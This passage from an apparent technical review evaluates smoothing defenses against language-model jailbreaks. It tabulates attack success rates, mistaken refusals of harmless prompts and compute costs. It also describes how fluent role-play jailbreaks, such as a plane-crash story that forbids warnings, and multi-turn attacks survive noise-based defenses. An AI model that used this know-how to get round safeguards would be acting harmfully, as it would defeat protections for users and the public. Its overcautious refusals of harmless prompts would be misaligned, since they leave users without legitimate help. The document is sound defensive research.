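| SpellCheck only | 42.9 | 81.9 | 29.7 | 80.1 | 55.5 | 89.2 |
| Summarize only | 29.1 | 63.1 | 25.7 | 73.7 | 42.5 | 83.4 |
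| Random choice of rewrites | 30.7 | 68.2 | 21.9 | 62.3 | 48.4 | 82.9 |
| Trained policy | 44.2 | 84.4 | 31.1 | 81.9 | 58.7 | 90.3 |

Perturbation lowers scores most on prompts with exact requirements. On Vicuna, swap noise lowers the InstructionFollow score by 60% and the AlpacaEval score by 32%, and the pattern is the same for the other two models. Although a model can often guess the topic of a misspelled request, it can't guess the exact wording of a phrase it has to reproduce.

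The closing phrase in the earlier poem example has 49 characters. If it appears in a 400-character prompt, 10% swap noise leaves it intact in fewer than 1% of copies. Patch noise leaves it intact in about three quarters, which helps explain why patch noise does better on this benchmark. Noise should damage code in much the same way as it damages exact phrases, although neither benchmark tests code separately. A programmer who pasted in 1,000 characters of code would get an answer about code with roughly 100 of those characters altered.

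Rewriting prompts preserves more accuracy on ordinary prompts, but the rewrites that stop the most attacks also reduce it the most. Summarize was the best single rewrite against PAIR, but it scored about the same as patch noise on InstructionFollow. SpellCheck kept most of Vicuna's score but stopped fewer attacks.

The trained policy has the best scores of any smoothing defense in the table. Its InstructionFollow score is somewhat inflated because Ji and colleagues trained it on 50 other prompts from that benchmark. On AlpacaEval, the fairer test, the policy loses only two or three points with Vicuna and GPT-3.5. With 200 prompts, a difference that small could be due to chance.

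Llama-2 does worse, with its InstructionFollow score falling from 44.7% to 31.1% under the policy and to 29.7% even under SpellCheck. Llama-2 does its own spell-checking, which should barely change a correctly written prompt, so the likely causes are faulty rewrites or mistaken refusals.

In 2026, Lin and colleagues repeated the InstructionFollow test with four models, including the newer Qwen2.5.

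| Defense | Vicuna | Llama-2 | Qwen2.5 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.1 | 36.6 | 61.6 | 63.2 |
| Perplexity filter | 37.7 | 36.2 | 61.0 | 62.5 |
| Erase-and-check | 19.3 | 17.2 | 34.4 | 47.2 |
| SmoothLLM | 19.8 | 17.0 | 31.3 | 44.0 |
| SemanticSmooth, random | 25.2 | 21.3 | 42.5 | 52.2 |
| SemanticSmooth, policy | 35.4 | 30.9 | 56.2 | 58.7 |
| Disrupt-and-Rectify, random | 30.5 | 28.7 | 52.4 | 56.4 |
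| Disrupt-and-Rectify, policy | 36.7 | 33.6 | 58.0 | 61.2 |

SmoothLLM roughly halves the scores of all three open models. Qwen2.5 follows instructions much better than Vicuna, but it keeps about the same share of its score (51% versus 52%). Even a better model can't follow a requirement that the noise has erased. The result also doesn't support the idea that GCG suffixes resist SmoothLLM on Qwen2.5 because that model reads misspelled text better, though a test of exact rules is a poor measure of general comprehension.

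Undefended Llama-2 scores 44.7% in one paper and 36.6% in the other, so scores are comparable only within each table. The perplexity filter lowers the score by less than one point on every model.

### Mistaken refusals

A low score could mean either that the user got a poor answer or that the model refused. With Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing, nearly all the loss must come from mistaken refusals. The model answers the original prompt whenever that prompt passes the vote, so its answers should be as good as they are without the defense.

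On Qwen2.5, the trained policy lowers the score from 61.6% to 58.0%. By this reasoning, it refuses about 6% of the instructions the model would otherwise have followed correctly. Across the four models, the same calculation gives 3% to 8% for the trained policy and 11% to 22% for randomly chosen rewrites. These are estimates from the scores, since Lin and colleagues don't count refusals separately.

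In an independent evaluation, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025, *SoK*) compared nine guardrails (separate safeguards placed around a model) on Llama-3-8B. They measured false positives with 805 AlpacaEval prompts and 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless questions that sound harmful. SmoothLLM, with 10% swap noise, had a comparatively high false positive rate.

The paper plots SmoothLLM's false positive rate on OR-Bench but does not give the number. Its ranking allows an estimate, because it rescales each rate so that the best guardrail scores 1 and the worst scores 0. The perplexity filter scores 1, and a version of SelfDefend, which uses a second language model to screen prompts, scores 0 with a rate of 22.1%. SmoothLLM scores 0.49, so its rate was about 11% if the perplexity filter flagged almost nothing.

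The noise may not cause all of that 11%. OR-Bench consists of questions chosen because models tend to refuse them, and Llama-3 would probably refuse some without any noise. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues' results imply that SmoothLLM stopped about 6% of harmless prompts on GPT-3.5.

Wang and colleagues suggest that defenses like SmoothLLM make such mistakes because they look for keywords without considering the context. Guardrails that read both the prompt and the response made fewer mistakes. WildGuard, a language model trained to detect harmful text, flagged more than 10% of the OR-Bench prompts when it read only the prompt and fewer than 5% when it also read the response.

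Using fewer copies to save computation can increase mistaken refusals. In the earlier example, each altered copy of a harmless prompt had a 10% chance of drawing an apology, and SmoothLLM with ten copies and the keyword rule returned an apology about 0.2% of the time. With two copies, it returns one 19% of the time, because a single apology ties the vote and a tie counts as 0.

### The tilted vote

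Robey and colleagues also propose a variant meant to restore performance on ordinary prompts. It changes the margin from 1/2 to

$$\gamma = \frac{N-1}{N},$$

and if the vote V is 0, the model answers the original prompt instead of returning a response to an altered copy.

With ten copies, the margin is 9/10, and the share of jailbroken responses must exceed it, so V is 1 only if all ten copies jailbreak the model. If the judge recognizes harmful content, a harmless prompt always gets V = 0 and the same answer as without a defense. This fits Robey and colleagues' report that the variant matched undefended performance on InstructionFollow at every noise level.

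However, the rule as written would not stop any attack that works without the defense. If noise breaks a GCG suffix in nine of ten copies, V is 0, so the model answers the original prompt with the suffix intact and complies. If the suffix works in all ten copies, V is 1, and the defense returns one of the ten harmful responses.

The reported results look nothing like that. The table gives attack success rates on JailbreakBench, in percent, with ten copies and 5% noise.

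| Attack and model | No defense | SmoothLLM | Tilted variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, Vicuna | 58 | 1 | 0 |
| GCG, GPT-3.5 | 34 | 1 | 2 |
| PAIR, Vicuna | 82 | 47 | 43 |
| PAIR, GPT-4 | 50 | 25 | 25 |

So the written rule can't have produced these numbers. One possible correction is to reverse the last step and use the keyword rule, so that the model answers the original prompt only if none of the ten responses contains a refusal phrase. That would stop nearly all GCG suffixes, but it could also block harmless prompts. If each altered copy of a harmless prompt had a 5% chance of producing a refusal phrase, the defense would refuse about 40% of such prompts. It could match undefended performance only if the altered copies almost never produced one.

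The PAIR results don't fit the reversed rule well either. The rule should be much stricter than a simple majority, yet PAIR's success rate on Vicuna hardly changes. For that to happen, nearly every PAIR prompt that works on a majority of the copies would have to work on all ten. The reason for the mismatch is therefore unclear, and the claim that the variant improves ordinary performance without weakening the defense is doubtful.

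Answering the original prompt can still work. Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing also does this, but only after a majority of acceptances, which is the safe way to do it.

### Running times

SmoothLLM needs N full responses for every prompt. The time this takes depends mostly on whether they run together.

Robey and colleagues report that SmoothLLM with swap noise on Vicuna takes 3.66 seconds per prompt with two copies and 4.21 seconds with ten, which is only 15% longer for five times as many copies. Lin and colleagues report 0.7 seconds for one copy, 1.6 for two and 7.7 for ten, so their time grows slightly faster than the number of copies. The difference is probably because Robey's team processed its copies in a batch and Lin's team ran them one after another.

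Batching helps because a graphics processor has to load the model's weights from memory for each new token, and with a single response this often takes longer than the arithmetic. Once the weights are loaded, the processor can compute the next token for ten responses almost as quickly as for one.

Running the ten copies in parallel reduces the user's wait but not the number of tokens the provider has to process, so the ten responses still use ten times the arithmetic of one. A busy provider already fills its batches with other users' prompts, so the nine extra copies take places that other paying customers could have used.

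Wang and colleagues found that SmoothLLM added a moderate delay, well below that of the slowest guardrails they tested, which generate long reasoning or analyze gradients. They also found that it used almost no extra memory, because SmoothLLM with a keyword rule doesn't load a second model. A version that used a language model as its judge would need more memory unless the protected model also served as the judge.

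Lin and colleagues' approach increases running time elevenfold with ten copies and more than doubles it with two, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that it "does not incur significant computational overhead". Two copies protect against GCG almost as well as ten. Depending on the kind of noise, GCG's success rate is 0.5% to 1.0% with two copies and 0% to 0.8% with ten, but this test did not include fluent jailbreaks.

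### Waiting for the vote

Chat services usually stream an answer, showing each word as the model writes it. SmoothLLM can't do this because it can't select a response to show until the judge has labeled all of them. The judge may also need the full response, since a response can open politely and turn harmful later. Wang and colleagues note the same problem for any guardrail that checks responses. A given detection model always took longer to check the response than to check the prompt.

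At 50 tokens per second, a 1,000-token answer takes 20 seconds to write. Without a defense, the user starts reading almost at once, but with SmoothLLM the user sees nothing for at least 20 seconds, even if all the copies run in parallel. The actual wait is usually longer, because voting can't start until the longest response is finished. If one of the ten responses runs to 1,500 tokens, the wait is 30 seconds plus the time for judging. The published timings measure total running time, so they don't show this difference in how long the user waits to start reading.

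Defenses that vote on the start of a response largely avoid the problem. RA-LLM needs only ten tokens from each copy, and RESTA can begin streaming after its first 20 tokens. Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing can stream its final answer, but only after finishing the rewrites, the responses and the vote.

### The cost of a long answer

The next table shows the computation for a 500-token prompt with a 1,500-token answer. It assumes that a rewritten prompt is as long as the original, that a judge reads each response and writes a ten-token verdict, and that noise doesn't change the number of tokens. It excludes the judge's instructions and any policy network.

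| Defense | Tokens the models read | Tokens the models write |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 1,500 |
| RA-LLM, 20 copies | 7,500 | 1,700 |
| SmoothLLM, 2 copies, keyword rule | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| SmoothLLM, 10 copies, keyword rule | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| SmoothLLM, 10 copies, language model as judge | 20,000 | 15,100 |
| SemanticSmooth, 10 copies | 25,000 | 20,100 |
| Disrupt-and-Rectify, 10 copies | 25,500 | 21,600 |

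The models write ten times as much text for SmoothLLM with ten copies, and more than 14 times as much for Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing. The user sees only 1,500 tokens of this text. SmoothLLM's real figures would be somewhat higher because misspelled words split into more tokens.

RA-LLM adds little computation for a long answer because it cuts off each copy's response, but this advantage disappears when the prompt is long and the answer short. For a 200-token answer about a 10,000-token document, RA-LLM would process 150,000 input tokens, while SmoothLLM with ten copies and the keyword rule would process 100,000. RA-LLM would process fewer if it stopped once the outcome was certain. If a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, a defense that runs all ten copies to the end also generates that reasoning ten times.

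Ji and colleagues acknowledge that SemanticSmooth's added computation is a drawback. They don't report its running times, so the comparison with SmoothLLM has to rely on counts like these.

### The comparison with GCG's queries

Attackers can reuse a suffix, as noted earlier, which already weakens Robey and colleagues' comparison of SmoothLLM's queries with GCG's 256,000. The comparison also counts all queries equally, though they differ a lot in size. In a GCG evaluation, the model reads a short prompt and an agreeing phrase in one pass and computes a loss. In a SmoothLLM query, it generates a complete answer, one token at a time. If a GCG evaluation covers about 70 tokens, the whole search processes about 18 million. For the prompt in the table above, SmoothLLM's nine extra copies add 18,000 tokens. The defender's added tokens therefore exceed the attacker's total after about 1,000 such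 prompts, compared with the 28,000 that counting model runs would suggest.

Robey and colleagues also call GCG "several thousand times slower" than SmoothLLM, but by their own figures it is roughly 1,300 to 2,200 times slower. GCG takes about 90 minutes to generate a suffix on an A100 or two hours on an A6000, while SmoothLLM takes between 3.3 and 4.4 seconds.

Counting queries greatly understates the computation that smoothing needs for language models, especially when the answers are long. The SmoothLLM paper points out that smoothing for images needs hundreds or thousands of queries per input, far more than SmoothLLM's 10 or 20. But an image classifier labels a picture in one pass, while a language model needs a pass for every token it writes. Ten 1,500-token answers therefore take about 15,000 passes, or 1,500 larger ones if the model generates the answers in a batch.

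## Independent tests on newer models and fluent jailbreaks

Most of the attack tests described so far come from people who had built one of these defenses, and most of the models date from 2023. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, August 2026) is an outside audit of SmoothLLM, SemanticSmooth and self-denoised smoothing on newer models. The audit also covered erase-and-check, a perplexity filter and a monitor for whole conversations.

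### Six open models and 100 public jailbreaks

The six models have 14 to 35 billion parameters, and anyone can download them. Pratap and colleagues ran them on a workstation through Ollama, a program for running language models locally. No provider moderates a model used this way, so its safety depends on its training and on any defense the user adds.

The 100 jailbreaks came from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, Discord and GitHub, and from prompts the researchers wrote. They are semantic jailbreaks, such as role-plays, invented personas and hypothetical scenarios, and average about 400 tokens. SmoothLLM made ten copies of each jailbreak with 10% swap noise. SemanticSmooth made seven rewrites of each, and self-denoised smoothing made seven copies, masking and refilling 30% of the tokens in each copy. Llama Guard 3 judged the responses, and three people checked a subset of its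 labels.

Before looking at the results, the researchers wrote down the assumption behind each defense and the results they would expect if semantic jailbreaks violated that assumption. For SmoothLLM and SemanticSmooth, they predicted that attacks would succeed at least as often as with no defense. The table gives the attack success rates in percent.

| Model | No defense | SmoothLLM | SemanticSmooth | Self-denoised | Erase-and-check | Perplexity filter |
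|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (14B) | 24 | 38 | 32 | 36 | 20 | 11 |
| Granite 4.1 (30B) | 56 | 49 | 62.5 | 28 | 43 | 52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 0 | 4 | 1.5 | 0 | 11 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| OLMo 3.1 (32B) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 (35B) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 13.33 | 15.17 | 16.00 | 10.66 | 13.16 | 11.53 |

None of the smoothing defenses changed the mean by more than chance could easily explain. The mean for self-denoised smoothing excludes 43 of 600 runs because they ended in errors. Results for individual models changed more. Under SmoothLLM, Phi-4's rate rose from 24% to 38%, while Granite's fell from 56% to 49%, a drop too small to distinguish from chance.

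Self-denoised smoothing cut Granite's rate by 28 points in the single-turn tests, a drop far too large to be explained by sampling error. Pratap and colleagues call Phi-4's 14-point rise the largest effect in those tests, but it is half the size of Granite's drop.

### Jailbreaks with no weak spot

SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes that a suffix stops working once enough of its characters change. Pratap and colleagues argue that a semantic jailbreak has no such suffix because its meaning is spread over the whole prompt. They print one full example, a long story about plane-crash survivors who must answer a village's questions in exchange for food. The story gives each survivor an area of expertise, explains why they ignore the law, and forbids warnings. With 10% swap noise, a five-letter word stays intact 59% of the time, and a reader can guess most of the altered words, so the story and its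 instruction to leave out warnings remain clear.

Faithful rewriting has a similar problem because it preserves the prompt's meaning, and here the meaning is the attack. Self-denoised smoothing leaves 70% of the tokens visible and asks the model to complete the text, and the most natural way to complete a damaged role-play is to restore it. The researchers suggest, however, that the masks sometimes removed enough of the story to help Granite refuse.

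The explanation is convincing for prompts like this one, but the audit doesn't test it directly. The final success rates are its evidence that α, the chance that one altered copy fails, is close to zero. Counting how many of the ten copies still worked for each prompt would have measured α itself.

PAIR's prompts are fluent and have no suffix, but the researchers also group PAIR with GCG, as attacks whose adversarial content usually sits in a compact suffix. Robey and colleagues found that SmoothLLM cut PAIR's success rate on Vicuna from 82% to 47%, so noise can stop some semantic jailbreaks. Public jailbreaks may withstand noise better than PAIR's prompts because people keep sharing the ones that work repeatedly, while PAIR stops as soon as a prompt works once.

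### Why noise might make a model less safe

Pratap and colleagues suggest that noise preserves a jailbreak's meaning but changes its wording on the surface, and that a model's refusals partly depend on that surface form. A model with strong safety training would still refuse, but one already close to complying might comply. This resembles the mismatched generalization that Wei and colleagues proposed, since safety training may include few misspelled requests. If they are right, more noise would widen the gap on borderline models, but the audit used only one noise level.

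Voting could also raise the success rate, even without noise. The undefended figure comes from one response per prompt, while SmoothLLM's comes from a vote over ten. A prompt that works 75% of the time would succeed in a ten-copy vote 92% of the time, while one that works 25% of the time would succeed only 2% of the time. Voting therefore helps the attacker when most of the successes come from prompts that usually work.

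This effect has a limit. If p is the chance that one copy works, the chance of winning the vote is

$$f(p)=\sum_{h=6}^{10}\binom{10}{h}p^h(1-p)^{10-h} \le 1.23\,p.$$

So voting alone could raise Phi-4's expected rate from 24% to at most about 29.5%, which leaves more than half of the rise unexplained. The researchers could have measured the effect of voting by running ten unaltered copies of each prompt and taking the same vote.

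For SemanticSmooth's seven copies, the same calculation gives a ceiling of about 30% for Phi-4, close to the measured 32%. But Pratap and colleagues report that the votes for each prompt tended to be nearly all safe or nearly all jailbroken, so voting could change little. SemanticSmooth's increases on Phi-4 and Granite are also small enough that they could be due to chance.

### Weaknesses of the audit

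Pratap and colleagues point out that 11 of the 30 combinations of model and defense did worse than the undefended model. However, four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without a defense, so the 20 combinations that included those models could not do better. Six of the other ten improved on the undefended model.

Five of the 11 increases occurred with erase-and-check or the perplexity filter. These defenses can block a prompt but don't alter it, so they can't make the model more likely to answer. But DeepSeek-R1 went from 0% to 11% with erase-and-check, and Gemma went from 0% to 5% with the perplexity filter. An 11-point rise from zero is unlikely to be ordinary sampling error. The runs probably differed in some other way, such as in their setup or the judge's errors, and the same problem could have contributed to Phi-4's 14-point rise.

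The audit also counts 91 jailbreaks as missed by erase-and-check even though every shortened version of the prompt was labeled unsafe. If "unsafe" means the filter's verdict, erase-and-check should have blocked all 91, because it needs only one flagged version to block a prompt. The mean attack success rate against it would then be about 8%, not 13%.

The statistical evidence for Phi-4's rise is modest. If SmoothLLM had no effect, a gap that large would occur about 3% of the time, but the researchers made many comparisons and didn't correct for this. Even among the ten comparisons on Phi-4 and Granite, the chance of at least one result below the usual 5% threshold would be 40% if no defense had any effect and the comparisons were independent.

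The test also treats the defended and undefended runs as separate samples, although they used the same prompts. A paired test would compare the number of prompts that began working with the defense to the number that stopped, which could make the evidence for a real increase much stronger or somewhat weaker. If 14 began working and none stopped, the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance would be about 1 in 8,000. If 38 began working and all 24 original successes stopped, it would be about 10%.

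Llama Guard 3 may not be a reliable judge here, because it made errors on PAIR prompts in the test by Hase and colleagues. Pratap and colleagues don't report how often their three human checkers agreed with it.

The plane-crash prompt ends by asking the model for a short answer if it has understood. A model could accept the scenario, reply that it understands, and write nothing harmful. If many of the 100 prompts end this way, some of the zeros could be acknowledgments rather than refusals.

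The attackers didn't adapt to the defenses. Pratap and colleagues reply that a defense that fails against ordinary public prompts can hardly be expected to resist adapted ones, which is reasonable. But the audit also didn't test the smoothing defenses on harmless prompts, so it can't show whether their small changes in safety come with worse responses for ordinary users.

### Nine attacks on Llama-3 and Vicuna

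In the 2025 guardrail comparison that supplied the false positive rates discussed earlier, Wang and colleagues also measured attack success on Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-13B. GPT-4o scored each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a jailbreak. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Attack | Llama-3, no defense | Llama-3, SmoothLLM | Vicuna, no defense | Vicuna, SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
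| GCG | 13 | 2 | 89 | 14 |
| Public jailbreaks | 7.8 | 11.5 | 47.4 | 40.2 |
| AutoDAN | 2 | 3 | 66 | 52 |
| TAP (a branching version of PAIR) | 13 | 14 | 53 | 84 |
| LLM-Fuzzer (mutated templates) | 49 | 50 | 82 | 51 |
| DrAttack (requests split into parts) | 10 | 15 | 78 | 41 |
| Requests in Bengali | 4.4 | 3.2 | 25.4 | 15.2 |
| ActorAttack (multi-turn) | 22.7 | 89.3 | 23.8 | 87.7 |
| X-Teaming (multi-turn) | 91 | 85 | 96 | 98 |

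SmoothLLM again stopped most GCG suffixes. On Llama-3 it had little effect on other attacks, but on Vicuna it also lowered the success rates of several fluent attacks, two of them by more than 30 points.

The test on public jailbreaks is better evidence than the Phi-4 result that smoothing can raise the success rate, because it used 1,000 prompts. The rate on Llama-3 rose from 7.8% to 11.5%, an increase that would occur by chance about 0.5% of the time. A vote over ten copies could explain a rise to at most 9.6%, though Wang and colleagues don't say how many copies they used. On Vicuna, the same prompts succeeded less often with smoothing.

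In both evaluations, public jailbreaks gained on the model with the lower nonzero starting rate (Phi-4 or Llama-3) and lost on the one with the higher rate (Granite or Vicuna). A simple model could explain this. Suppose that noise breaks a share b of the jailbreaks that work and undoes a share w of the refusals. A success rate of s then becomes

$$s' = s(1-b) + (1-s)w,$$

which is higher than s whenever $s < w/(b+w)$. If noise broke 30% of working jailbreaks and undid 5% of refusals, it would raise any success rate below about 14% and lower any above it. On a model that already refuses most attacks, there are few jailbreaks to break and many refusals to undo. Four results are too few to establish this pattern, and b and w surely vary between models.

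The ActorAttack results look wrong. This attack spreads a harmful request over several harmless-looking turns, and its success rate jumped to almost 90% on both models. The model can still refuse an attempt that SmoothLLM lets through, so the share of attempts let through usually differed from the share that ended in a jailbreak, often by a lot. For ActorAttack, the two shares are identical on both models, and the only other match is GCG on Llama-3. For X-Teaming on Vicuna, more attacks succeeded (98%) than got past SmoothLLM (97%), which is impossible under the paper's definition of success. An error in how the test ran or scored multi-turn conversations is more likely than a real jump of this size.

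Because of that one result, SmoothLLM ranks last of the 13 guardrail configurations on Llama-3. The average attack success rate over the nine attacks is 30.3% with SmoothLLM and 23.7% with no defense. If ActorAttack is excluded, the averages are 23.0% and 23.8%. SmoothLLM would then still do poorly, about level with the perplexity filter and with Llama Guard applied only to prompts.

TAP's increase on Vicuna is also unreliable. The perplexity filter let every TAP prompt through, yet TAP's success rate was 83% with the filter and 53% with no defense. The undefended rate was probably unusually low.

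Classifiers trained to detect harmful prompts did much better than SmoothLLM on the public jailbreaks. With WildGuard screening the prompts, 0.4% succeeded on Llama-3, compared with 11.5% for SmoothLLM. Because these jailbreaks were public, some may have been in the classifiers' training data. Nearly all the guardrails failed against X-Teaming, which adapts its attack during the conversation.

### JailbreakBench and a test of 49 models

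JailbreakBench and the SmoothLLM paper share an author, Robey, so agreement between them isn't independent confirmation. Robey is one of the benchmark's four joint first authors and, according to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, contributed significantly to its code, particularly for the defenses. The benchmark does include results unfavorable to SmoothLLM, such as the one for RandomSearch on Vicuna.

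Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *PandaGuard*, have no such connection. They built a framework with 19 attacks and 12 defenses, including SmoothLLM, and used it to test 49 models. They counted an attack as successful only if the judge gave the response the maximum score of 10. On average, defenses reduced success rates by a third to a half, but that figure combines several kinds of defense and doesn't show the effect of SmoothLLM alone.

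Attack success rates varied widely by model. Without any defense, they were below 3% for Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o but above 20% for DeepSeek-R1. Shen and colleagues found that newer models weren't always safer, as Qwen3 models could do worse than Qwen2.5. They also found that no defense was best on every measure, and that different judges gave noticeably different results.

### Different procedures under the same name

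Published results for "SmoothLLM" don't always come from the same algorithm. *NonTextual Target Attack* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that makes five altered copies at a perturbation rate of 1%, then runs the model only on the last one, without a vote.

| Evaluation | Perturbation rate | Copies | How the defense picks a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pratap and colleagues | 10% | 10 | Majority vote |
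| Wang and colleagues | 10% | Not stated | Vote with a keyword rule |
| Huang and colleagues | 1% | 5 made, 1 used | Response to the last copy |

At 1% noise, a GCG prompt of average length (168 characters) would have one changed character, compared with 16 at the usual 10%. That character would fall outside the suffix about 43% of the time. If the program rounds down as SmoothLLM does, a prompt shorter than 100 characters wouldn't change at all. A high success rate against this version is therefore very weak evidence of how well the attack would work against SmoothLLM with ten copies and 10% noise.

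### Use outside research

The Pratap and Wang teams installed the defenses themselves for their experiments, and neither names a provider that uses smoothing in a live service. The Wang team's survey of guardrails includes several from AI companies, such as OpenAI's moderation classifier and Meta's Prompt Guard. Those tools classify text directly rather than voting over altered copies.

Someone who runs a model locally could add any of the audited defenses without retraining the model. But for single prompts, Pratap and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters more than the defense. Attacks succeeded less often against Gemma, DeepSeek-R1, OLMo and Qwen without a defense than against Phi-4 or Granite with any defense.

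That advice doesn't apply to longer conversations. When the researchers split harmful requests over four turns, DeepSeek-R1 complied 76% of the time, Qwen 35%, Gemma 21% and OLMo 5%, even with the conversation monitor running. They didn't test any smoothing defense on these attacks, although some of them succeeded against all six models.
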